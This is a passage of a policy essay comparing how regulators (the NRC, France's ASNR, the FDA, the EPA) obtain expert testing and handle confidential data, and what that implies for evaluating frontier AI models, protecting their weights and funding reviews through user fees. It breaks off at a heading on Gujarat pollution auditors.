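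In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let companies change some calculation methods without asking it first. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, a company would need an acceptable programme for validating its methods. The NRC would then have to look for some disagreements over a new method after the company had already adopted it.

### The AP600 experiments in Japan and Oregon

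In older reactors, pumps force emergency water into the core. Westinghouse designed the AP600 to release its pressure through valves and then let water flow in by gravity. Gravity needs no power supply, but it pushes water only weakly, so a small pocket of steam in the wrong place might hold the water back. NRC staff thought nobody had tested the existing computer programs well enough under these conditions.

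Westinghouse planned experiments only at low pressure. Taylor, the NRC's senior staff official, told the commissioners in January 1992 that in several kinds of accident the gravity-fed systems would have to start while the pressure was still high. His staff wanted Westinghouse to run high-pressure tests. They also wanted to run their own and considered several ways to do it.

| Option | Estimated cost to the NRC | Main drawback |
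|---|---|---|
| Share Westinghouse's low-pressure rig at Oregon State University | No estimate | Conflict of interest, and Westinghouse would use it first |
| Build a small low-pressure rig | $2 million | No high-pressure tests |
| Adapt a large high-pressure rig in Japan | $5 million | Imperfect match to the AP600, and Westinghouse feared exposing its design to Japanese competitors |
| Build a high-pressure rig in the United States | $25–30 million | About two years to build |

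The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was not yet convinced that the NRC needed a high-pressure rig. It also questioned concerns about conflicts of interest, because the agency and the industry had successfully shared test rigs before.

By July 1992 Westinghouse had decided to run high-pressure tests in Italy after all. Morrison (1992), who chaired an outside committee that reviewed the NRC's research, reported why the NRC also supported the Japanese tests. The Italian rig had 1/395 of the AP600's volume and the Japanese one 1/30, so comparing them would show whether size affected the results. The NRC also wanted to try accidents slightly worse than those the AP600 had to withstand, in case the reactor's performance suddenly deteriorated just beyond that point. The planned budget had risen to about $10 million, but an American rig would have cost $40–50 million.

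*NRC confirmatory AP600 safety system phase I testing* reports that in the tests in Japan, the safety systems worked as designed and the core was in no danger of overheating. The researchers identified three effects for further study, including sudden condensation of steam, which could slam water through the pipes. Shotkin and Kukita (1997) later identified processes in the tests that could delay the release of pressure or the flow of water from the main tank.

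The NRC eventually used Westinghouse's rig in Oregon, mainly to study long-term cooling. *Results from the NRC AP600 testing program at the Oregon State University* reports ten successful tests. The agency had feared that its own data might arrive only after it had certified the design, but the review took more than six years, from June 1992 to September 1998 (Travers, 1999, *Final Rule -- AP600 Design Certification*), and the tests were finished in time to help with it.

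The NRC's spending on these experiments was worthwhile even though they found no fault that stopped the AP600. Westinghouse decided to run high-pressure tests only after NRC staff had argued that it needed them, and only people who understood the design could have made that argument. The agency also gained a program it could use with more confidence on later reactors.

Nobody built an AP600, but Westinghouse enlarged it into the AP1000, the design of the two large reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. The NRC paid for eight more tests in Oregon that simulated accidents more severe than the AP1000 was required to withstand. Woods, Groome and Reyes found that if two of four relief valves failed, the water level fell below the top of the simulated core. A regulator needs to know how many failures a design can tolerate, but a company has little reason to pay for such tests once it has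 met the legal requirement.

### Laboratories with more than one customer

The NRC worried about sharing the Oregon rig because of section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires anyone who wants an NRC contract for research or advice to disclose other work that might bias them. A laboratory that advises the NRC on fuel, for example, might have a conflict if it also advises a company that makes fuel. The agency may sign the contract if a conflict is unlikely or the contract's terms can prevent it. Otherwise, it may sign only if it decides the work is in the country's interest, and it must still limit the conflict as far as it can.

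In 2010 the NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the agency was obeying this law. Its auditors checked a random sample of 37 of the 186 laboratory agreements, and 35 of the files addressed conflicts of interest. Six files recorded a potential conflict, which managers had waived in three cases and resolved in the other three. If the sample was typical, about 30 of all the agreements had a potential conflict and about 15 had a waiver.

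The audit is decent evidence that managers followed the procedure, at least in 2009, but much weaker evidence that the advice was impartial, because the auditors reviewed the paperwork, not the quality of the advice, and managers relied partly on what the laboratories disclosed.

The NRC may also use waivers because it has few alternatives. In 20 of the 38 justifications the auditors examined, managers had not effectively shown why they needed an Energy Department laboratory, and 32 contained no evidence that anyone had considered a commercial firm. The agency had known about its dependence for years. Travers (1999), in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, reported to the commissioners on who else could do the work if conflicts of interest disqualified the laboratories.

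The laboratories' largest customer is the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. The October 2026 rule on reusing test-reactor data makes this more awkward, because a laboratory could help a company develop a reactor, help the department authorise a test version and then advise the NRC on the commercial one.

*NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the NRC received nearly 140 comments on the rule. Opponents feared that some of the data would be classified, which would prevent civilian oversight. The agency replied that it was not delegating its reviews to another department or giving them up.

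That promise depends on having staff who can question a laboratory's work. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time jobs at the NRC. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, reports that the agency also plans to "right-size" its research programme and draw more on the Energy Department's laboratories. Section 170A can require a laboratory to disclose its other customers, but the NRC still needs staff who can tell when the laboratory is wrong. The NRC should at least avoid hiring a laboratory to review a reactor it helped to develop or authorise.

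### France merges its experts with its regulator

France had the clearest division between expert advice, provided by the IRSN, and regulatory decisions, made by the ASN, until its government concluded that this arrangement was slowing it down. In February 2023, while preparing to build new reactors, the government announced that it would merge most of the IRSN into the ASN. Deputies rejected the plan that March, after complaining that the government had not prepared it properly.

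*Les conséquences d’une éventuelle réorganisation de l’ASN et de l’IRSN* (Fugit and Piednoir, 2023), a report from parliament's science office, then backed a single independent authority. Supporters of the single authority expected it to make decisions faster, because files would no longer pass between two organisations, and to give the public a clearer message in an emergency.

The main objection was that the body making a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it, as the CGT, one of France's largest trade unions, argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN*. Suppose an expert thinks a cracked pipe needs replacing now and the regulator would accept a repair next year. Under the old system, the expert worked for a separate institution, and the regulator had to explain publicly why it disagreed. In a merged body, a manager could settle the disagreement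 before anyone outside heard about it. The argument is a good one, even though the union also had jobs and working conditions to protect.

In early 2024 a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, deleted the article that created the new authority. The full chamber approved the merger anyway, and it became law on 21 May. The law requires the authority to distinguish between the person responsible for assessing a case and the person who prepares the decision, though both work for the authority.

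The new authority, the ASNR, opened on 1 January 2025 (ASNR, 2026). The merger was planned to combine 1,600 IRSN employees with 500 ASN officials, according to a record of an Assemblée nationale hearing. The IRSN's service supplying radiation badges to workers was to go to the CEA, a public research body that develops nuclear technology and runs its own nuclear sites.

On 1 March 2026 the ASNR declared itself "fully operational" and described its in-house expertise as part of the basis for its technical autonomy. According to the ASNR's annual report, its director general wrote that the work of the two former bodies had continued without interruption and that internal reorganisation would go on in 2026. This is a reasonable first sign that the merger did not stop inspections or reviews, but it is the authority's own assessment. It also doesn't show that decisions are faster or that experts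 still feel free to disagree.

The chairman of an Assemblée nationale hearing reminded the authority's leaders that it also owed parliament a report by July 2025 on how the reform had gone. A more useful test would compare how long similar decisions took before and after the merger, and how often the published expert opinion differed from the decision. If those differences disappeared soon after the merger, that would be some evidence for the critics' fear.

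A regulator can rely on in-house experts, but it also needs a second opinion from outside. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards could question the NRC's plan for the AP600 in a public letter. France also has standing groups of outside experts who advise the regulator, and their published opinions matter more now that the IRSN no longer publishes its own.

### National laboratories and classified AI tests

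Governments have reason to use these laboratories to test AI models, because a tester has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one. Much of that knowledge is secret by law, and most employees of AI companies have no clearance to see it, so they can't write the hardest questions or mark the answers.

In April 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment. That November, NIST announced a task force of several agencies to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and other dangers.

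The NNSA and its laboratories later worked with Anthropic on a tool to detect requests for dangerous nuclear knowledge, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that, under the May 2026 agreements, the American AI centre also tests models from those three companies in classified environments.

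The laboratories are also the AI companies' customers and partners. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI agreed to study how much a model could help people with laboratory work in biology. The NNSA (2025) later announced that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer for its own research. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes similar work at Livermore (LLNL) and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories. Livermore is also contributing with industry partners to projects in the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science.

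A laboratory that has built its research around one company's models has something to lose if the government restricts them. That doesn't prove it would soften a finding, and using a model every day may even help its staff notice faults. Section 170A applies only to the NRC's contracts, so an AI regulator would need a similar rule requiring laboratories to disclose their dealings with developers. The few AI developers work with many of the same laboratories, so the regulator would probably have to grant waivers often, and should publish them.

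Secrecy makes a biased or careless AI test harder to detect than a flawed reactor experiment. Engineers anywhere could read about the AP600 tests and dispute the conclusions, but few people are allowed to see a classified test of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapon designs, and they could also check each other's AI tests. Without revealing the questions, the regulator could then publish which laboratories did the work, whether they agreed and whether the model had crossed a limit set beforehand.

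## Access to proprietary designs and the law that protects them

Most of the confidential information that safety regulators hold belongs to companies. A drug company tells the FDA how it makes a drug, and Westinghouse showed the NRC how its computer programs model reactor accidents, although a rival could profit from either. Companies disclose this information because they can't sell without approval, and because an official who leaks it can go to prison. Regulators get much of what they need this way, but the confidentiality also prevents doctors, independent researchers and people living near a reactor from seeing some of the evidence behind decisions that affect them.

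### Getting the information and deciding where to keep it

A regulator that approves products before sale has the easiest access. If the FDA asks a sponsor for a missing study and the sponsor refuses, the agency can reject the application without going to court. This power works best for documents the regulator knows about. The FAA couldn't ask for Boeing's alarming simulator test of MCAS because the agency didn't know about the test.

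Inspectors can look for records that nobody submitted. FDA inspectors may enter a drug factory at any reasonable time, and refusing them is a crime. In the Zolgensma case, inspectors who visited the laboratory learned of errors they could not have found by reading the application.

NHTSA receives no applications, so it has to demand information after cars are sold. It can order a carmaker to hand over documents and answer questions about a suspected defect. Carmakers must also send it regular figures on injury claims and other warning signs, a duty Congress created in 2000 after a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres. These powers are broad, but the agency may not know what to ask until a defect has injured people. By then the company expects lawsuits and has a reason to answer narrowly.

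Agencies also differ in whether they keep their own copies of the information. The FDA receives nearly everything, including patient-level data, so its staff can return to an old application when a new danger appears. The FAA often leaves detailed drawings and calculations with the manufacturer, and its engineers view them there. This reduces the risk of a leak, but an engineer who wants to recheck something years later depends on the company's archive. It also keeps the documents from the public, because the Freedom of Information Act normally covers only records that an agency has obtained.

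NRC staff can read a company's working documents at the company's offices or in an online reading room without taking copies, but the company must formally submit anything the staff rely on for a safety finding.

### Trade secrets and other confidential information

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, uses an old and broad definition of a trade secret, which covers any formula, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors without it. The FDA's definition is narrower, because the secret must relate directly to how a company makes its product. The FDA classes other valuable information that a company normally keeps private, such as an unpublished trial result, as confidential commercial information. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of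 Complete Response Letters* (2025), an FDA task force found in 2010 that the agency put a "substantial amount" of what it received into this category.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals proprietary information without legal authority can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. The Act covers official decisions to publish as well as leaks, but Congress can pass a law that authorises an agency to publish.

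Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute*, courts from 1974 treated a company's mandatory submissions as confidential only if releasing them would make it harder for the government to get such information in future or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

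The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for data on stores that accept food stamps. A trial court ordered the department to release the data because the release would not cause the stores substantial competitive harm, and the department did not appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade group, took over the case and won by six votes to three. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the ruling means that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

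A company therefore no longer has to show that publication would substantially harm its competitive position. The ruling also gives officials more influence over what the public can see, because their assurance of privacy helps make a document confidential. A 2016 law limits this somewhat by requiring an agency to reasonably foresee some harm from releasing a document before withholding it.

Companies that submit secrets to the NRC must mark them and explain under oath why they deserve protection, and they usually file a second version with the secrets removed. The NRC can reject the claim, and it can publish even a genuine trade secret if the public's need to know outweighs the harm to the company. Westinghouse challenged that rule in the 1970s and lost. Companies may also mark documents they send to the FDA, but FDA staff do much of the work of deciding what to remove when somebody asks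 for a document. If the staff plan to release something that might be confidential, they normally have to warn the company, which has a few days to object and can then sue.

The law can protect a company's investment without secrecy. For five years after the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, makers of generic copies generally can't rely on the original company's trials to get their own approval. For biological drugs, such as antibodies, the period is 12 years. Rivals can still read whatever the FDA publishes about the trials during that time.

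### Monsanto's pesticide data

In 1978 Congress applied the same idea to pesticides, which the EPA has to approve. The EPA could show a company's health and safety data to the public, but not to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. It could also use one company's data to judge a rival's application. For new active ingredients, the original company got ten years of exclusive use of its data. A rival that relied on other data had to offer to compensate the company that submitted it, until 15 years after the submission.

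Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. It sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

The U.S. Supreme Court began by considering whether data can be property. A company can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and if the company goes bankrupt, the secret passes to the bankruptcy trustee along with its other assets. Missouri law recognised trade secrets as property, so the Constitution protected Monsanto's data to the extent that they qualified as trade secrets. But the owner loses this property once others know the secret, even if the data are still useful.

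To decide when disclosure amounts to a taking, the justices then looked mainly at whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy under the law in force when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Whether disclosure is a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets and the EPA accepted as such | Yes, unless the company receives adequate compensation |
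| From 1 October 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use or compensation, with most safety data open to the public | No |

Monsanto had argued that the Trade Secrets Act protected its pre-1972 data. The justices replied that the Act penalised unauthorised leaks but did not promise that Congress would never authorise disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed and thought that publishing those data would also be a taking. For data from 1972 to September 1978, Monsanto could rely on an explicit government guarantee. After that, Monsanto knew the new terms and continued to submit data in exchange for permission to sell.

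Even if the law took Monsanto's property, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not keep its data secret. The government may take property for a public use if it pays, and Congress had a public purpose in avoiding duplicate research and getting new products to buyers sooner. The Court therefore held that the trial judge should not have blocked the law.

The most doubtful step in the Court's reasoning is calling the submission voluntary, since a company that refused would have had to leave the market. The Court reasoned that Monsanto accepted the government's power to restrict pesticide sales, and so had to accept reasonable conditions on them. This is persuasive for pesticides, which are designed to be poisonous. But in a 2015 case about raisins, the Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary food as a special benefit that the government could exchange for a farmer's property.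 And in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Advance notice in a statute therefore gives a government that wants to publish safety data a strong but not certain defence.

### Outsiders who want to check the regulator

The trial judge in the Monsanto case seemed to think that the EPA's decision to approve a pesticide gave the public all the reassurance it needed. That view assumes the EPA is right. Opponents of secrecy argue that if a regulator misreads the evidence or gives in to pressure, nobody outside can find out.

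The flu drug Tamiflu is their best-known example. Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling it, partly because published articles suggested that it prevented serious complications. Researchers from Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence, spent years trying to get the full trial reports before the EMA and the manufacturer, Roche, provided them. In 2014 the researchers reported that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

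The FDA had seen much of the evidence earlier and had not let Roche claim that Tamiflu prevented serious complications, so the case doesn't show that secrecy misled the FDA. Secrecy harmed the people who had to decide how much Tamiflu to buy without seeing what the FDA had seen.

Europe has since gone further than the United States in disclosure. In October 2016 the EMA began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit, after removing personal details and a limited amount of commercial information. PTC Therapeutics, the maker of ataluren, tried to stop the EMA from giving another company a report on one of PTC's trials. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against PTC because the company had not shown specifically how release would harm it, a requirement close to the opposite of the American rule after *Argus Leader*.

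Defenders of secrecy say publication will make companies less willing to invest or to be candid with regulators. Drug companies have continued to apply for European approval, which is evidence against the stronger version of this claim, though they need access to such a large market and may write more guarded reports. The resources needed for publication have been a more obvious problem. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed routine publication for new medicines only in 2023.

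### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter explaining why. Until recently it treated most of these letters as confidential and left companies to describe them. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026) reports that in 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA gave, or 14 percent. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026), seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases said so.

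In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters about drugs it had since approved. That September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly, with company names but without trade secrets. The new policy included drugs that were still unapproved, but one of the FDA's own regulations forbids it to reveal before approval that an application exists, as Jungman (2025) points out in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*. The FDA had previously said that it would have to change its regulations before publishing such letters, according to CSPI (2026), a consumer group.

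In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to involve companies more and to redact its drug rejection letters properly, citing published letters that still contained confidential details. The FDA stopped publishing the letters. It confirmed the pause in July and then released 14 letters within days, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). Meanwhile, BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the administration planned to propose a rule in October that would give the publication policy a legal basis. In early October the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) repeated the agency's commitment to openness about its scientific reasons. By 12 November the FDA appeared to have paused publication again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial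 speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

The 2015 comparison is strong evidence that the public can't rely on companies to report a regulator's concerns, but it provides little evidence about whether those concerns were justified. Capricor, whose muscular dystrophy treatment the FDA had rejected, accused the agency of misinterpreting its data and complained that the agency had published the rejection letter without warning. Readers can see what the FDA thought from the letter, but they would also need the trial results to decide who was right.

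The lawyer Eva Temkin argued in June that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the law and may hinder discussion between the FDA and sponsors, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The legal objection is serious, but new regulations could resolve it. The practical problem of staffing may last longer. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who decided against publishing the letters, later said that the difficulty had been finding enough staff to redact them, not opposition from industry. The FDA could borrow from the NRC and have each sponsor propose redactions, with reasons, within a week or two of receiving a letter. Sponsors would have warning before publication, and the FDA would have less work while still deciding what to redact.

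### AI model weights

Evaluators of AI models may see two different kinds of secret. Test transcripts and descriptions of safeguards are like the contents of a drug application, since a rival could learn from them but would still have to develop its own model. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds, are the product itself. Unlike someone who stole the plans for a reactor, who would still have to build it, someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run the model on rented computers, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The main remedies in trade-secret law, prison sentences and compensation, would not recover those copies.

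Each extra copy of a model's weights adds to the risk of theft. If five evaluators each held a copy and each had a 2 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 10 percent. The FAA's practice of viewing designs at the manufacturer therefore suits weights better than the FDA's practice of collecting copies.

A test on the developer's premises can still be thorough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that serious audits will probably require access to a model's internal workings or the ability to retrain it. They suggest that auditors work at the company or on monitored devices, as buyers do when they examine a rival's secrets before a merger. Secure hardware could also hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried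 this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

AI evaluators currently have weaker access rights than FAA engineers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, describes access that companies grant at their discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Brundage and colleagues usefully propose that auditors assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason. But the Council warns that a body with guaranteed access to every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

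### Rules for evaluators and for publication

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June policy framework that the law forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, including a model's architecture, size and cost. They could generally publish anything else, including criticism of the developer. They would see unredacted risk reports and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. Anyone with access that could be misused, such as access to a model without its safeguards, would need security proportionate to the risk.

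The security duty is sensible, because someone who broke into an evaluator's account could misuse an unprotected model without stealing the weights. Small evaluators may struggle to afford the required security, so the government might have to lend them a secure place to work.

The ban on keeping information makes sense for weights but is harder to justify for transcripts. If an evaluator reports that a model helped with a cyberattack and the developer denies it, the evaluator needs the transcripts to defend the finding. The NRC's rule would work better. Evaluators could look at anything, but whatever they relied on for a conclusion would go into a protected government file. If that seemed too risky, the developer could keep the records and give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each one, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone altered the file, the code would no longer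 match.

Most of the public will see only what developers and governments choose to publish. California's 2025 law on frontier models lets developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). Reports of serious incidents are exempt from public-records requests, although the state will publish anonymized annual summaries (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). Hattingh warns in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that developers may use trade-secret claims to avoid accountability.

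Another California law, which has no exception for trade secrets, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a general summary of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's xAI sued, citing the property right that the Supreme Court recognised in the Monsanto case. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the judge also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed, and as of July a ruling was expected later in the year, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

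In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a general summary would reveal much of value. He thinks California's position is weaker for models released before the law took effect, because their developers can no longer avoid the condition by staying out of the market. The raisin case raises a further difficulty because a court might regard a chatbot as an ordinary product, though it would find that harder with a model that can help people make biological weapons.

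Congress can still set disclosure rules before developers have submitted years of test results under a promise of secrecy. Under *Argus Leader*, results that a developer keeps private and gives to the American AI centre under a non-disclosure agreement are likely to stay secret, even if publishing them would do little commercial harm. A testing law could instead require the regulator to publish each model's results and the reasons for allowing or blocking its release, but to withhold weights, secret test questions and anything that would help someone carry out an attack.

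## Industry fees, review deadlines and who pays the tester

Regulators need paid staff to review drug trials, retest cars and redact letters. American taxpayers paid for nearly all drug review until 1992. Drug companies now pay for most of it through user fees, which a regulator charges the companies it regulates to fund its work.

How much power a company gains by paying its tester depends mostly on whether it can switch to another one. Critics of industry money often overlook this and treat all such payments as the same problem.

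| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | What a company can do about a strict tester | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fee set by law and paid to the regulator | No one, because there is only one regulator | Appeal, sue or lobby for a different law | FDA drug review |
| A fee paid to a tester the company chooses | The company | Hire a different one next time | Europe's vehicle testers |
| A common fund that assigns testers | Whoever runs the fund, sometimes by lottery | Complain to the fund | A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India |

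### The Prescription Drug User Fee Act

By the late 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers for the applications it received. The average review took 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Companies were losing years of patent protection to these delays. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters because their friends were dying while waiting for drugs. Drug companies agreed to pay fees if the money went to faster reviews, and Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992.

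A sponsor pays the fee when it applies, and the FDA keeps the money whether or not it approves the drug. RAPS reports that an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year, and that companies also paid an annual fee of just over $400,000 for each approved product. The law forbids Congress to replace its own funding with the fees.

In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months. For drugs that might be a significant improvement, which get priority review, it aims to decide 90 percent within six months. A rejection counts as a decision, and no law requires the agency to meet the deadlines. For entirely new drugs, the period starts after the 60-day check for completeness, so a standard review takes about twelve months from submission and a priority review about eight.

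Reviews did become much faster, with the average falling to 19 months by 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) compares an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with medians of 12 and 8 months today. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because a few very long reviews raise an average but hardly affect a median. The Chamber, a business lobby, also reports that the United States is now the first country to approve about 70 percent of new medicines, whereas in 1992 other countries approved 70 percent first.

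The Act expires every five years. BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) lists renewals in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The FDA has come to depend on the fees, which covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs in 2008 and have paid for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs in recent years.

### Renewing the fees in 2027

A single company can't threaten to withhold its fee, because it has nowhere else to get American approval. The industry as a whole has more influence, because the FDA negotiates the fees and deadlines with it before each renewal. For the current round, the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patients, consumer groups and others. Many of the industry sessions were technical and several were on the same day, so the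 count overstates the difference. But at the end of the negotiations, patient and consumer groups were still asking the FDA to hold short meetings to explain the technical content, and asking whether it would publish the recommended changes to the law.

The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews, which risks giving them leverage over the agency. The objection is fair, although the companies still need the agreement of Congress, which decides the final wording and must pass a law to renew the fees, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

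The FDA's current authority to collect drug user fees ends on 30 September 2027. The agency published its proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026, held a public meeting in September and took comments until 16 October. The proposal would keep the existing review periods and add outside assessments of why applications fail at the first attempt, according to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026). It would also allow a discretionary, one-time extension of a deadline, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

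Congress has yet to pass the renewal. A senior FDA official predicts that November's election results won't affect it, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. If Congress missed the deadline, the FDA could no longer collect the fees that pay many of its reviewers, so the agency has a strong reason to reach an agreement the industry will support.

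### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether deadlines lead to worse decisions. They found that once the Act was in force, the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks before its deadlines. They also found that 14 percent of new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had to leave the market or carry a "black box", the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 3 percent of those approved at other times.

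The FDA challenged Carpenter's data, and he admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings. He replied that the FDA had missed many too, and put his data online. In the corrected results, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a serious safety problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

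That is about 13 drugs compared with 11. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time. But with so few cases, the dispute over individual drugs matters. If three of the 13 were actually approved outside the two-month period, the result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The dispute continued for years. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious alternative explanations. One could be that some drugs are harder to evaluate. A drug with a worrying side effect will probably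 take up the whole review period, and it may cause safety problems later however long the FDA spends on it.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Its measure also included public safety alerts.

| What happened after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| Drugs with at least one safety event | 71 of 222 (32 percent) |
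| Events in total | 123 (3 withdrawals, 61 black-box warnings, 59 safety alerts) |
| Rate of events for drugs approved within 60 days of the deadline | 1.9 times that of other drugs |
| Rate of events for drugs reviewed in under 200 days | 0.46 times that of other drugs |

This supports Carpenter's finding, though some of the same drugs appear in both studies. The drugs reviewed fastest, shown in the last row of the table, had fewer than half as many safety events, which suggests that hurried reviews were not the main cause. The most likely explanation is that reviewers finish easy cases early and difficult ones pile up at the deadline, when pressure to finish may make some of those decisions worse. In a 2002 government survey, 18 percent of FDA reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality.

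Even if the deadlines cause some harm, faster approval may be worth it. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the first ten years of the Act benefited patients and companies by $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. For an extreme upper limit on the harm, they blamed the Act for all the harm done by drugs that the FDA approved in that period and that later left the market, which came to 56,000 years of life lost.

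The estimate of the benefit includes the companies' extra profits. At the conversion's implied rate of $100,000 per year of life, the patients' share alone, $7 billion to $20 billion, is worth 70,000 to 200,000 years of life. The low end of that range is only slightly above the upper limit on the harm, and the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. The Act probably did more good than harm, but nobody has measured the margin well.

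### Separating the money from the deadline

All the drugs in these deadline studies went through a review system that fees helped to pay for, so the fees can't explain why drugs approved near a deadline did worse than the rest. Comparing reviews before and after 1992 doesn't separate the effects of the fees from those of the deadlines, because the two were introduced together.

Fees and deadlines don't have to go together. The 180-day deadline of 1962 came without fees, and the FDA regularly missed it for lack of staff. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter and other colleagues found that reviews became faster as the FDA hired more people, whether taxes or fees paid their salaries. KFF Health News reports that Carpenter would rather give the agency more staff than stricter deadlines.

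A fee could influence a regulator in other ways that none of these studies measures, for example by making its managers think of drug companies as customers. The studies give some reason to worry about firm deadlines, but very little evidence on whether a fee fixed by law makes a regulator lenient.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

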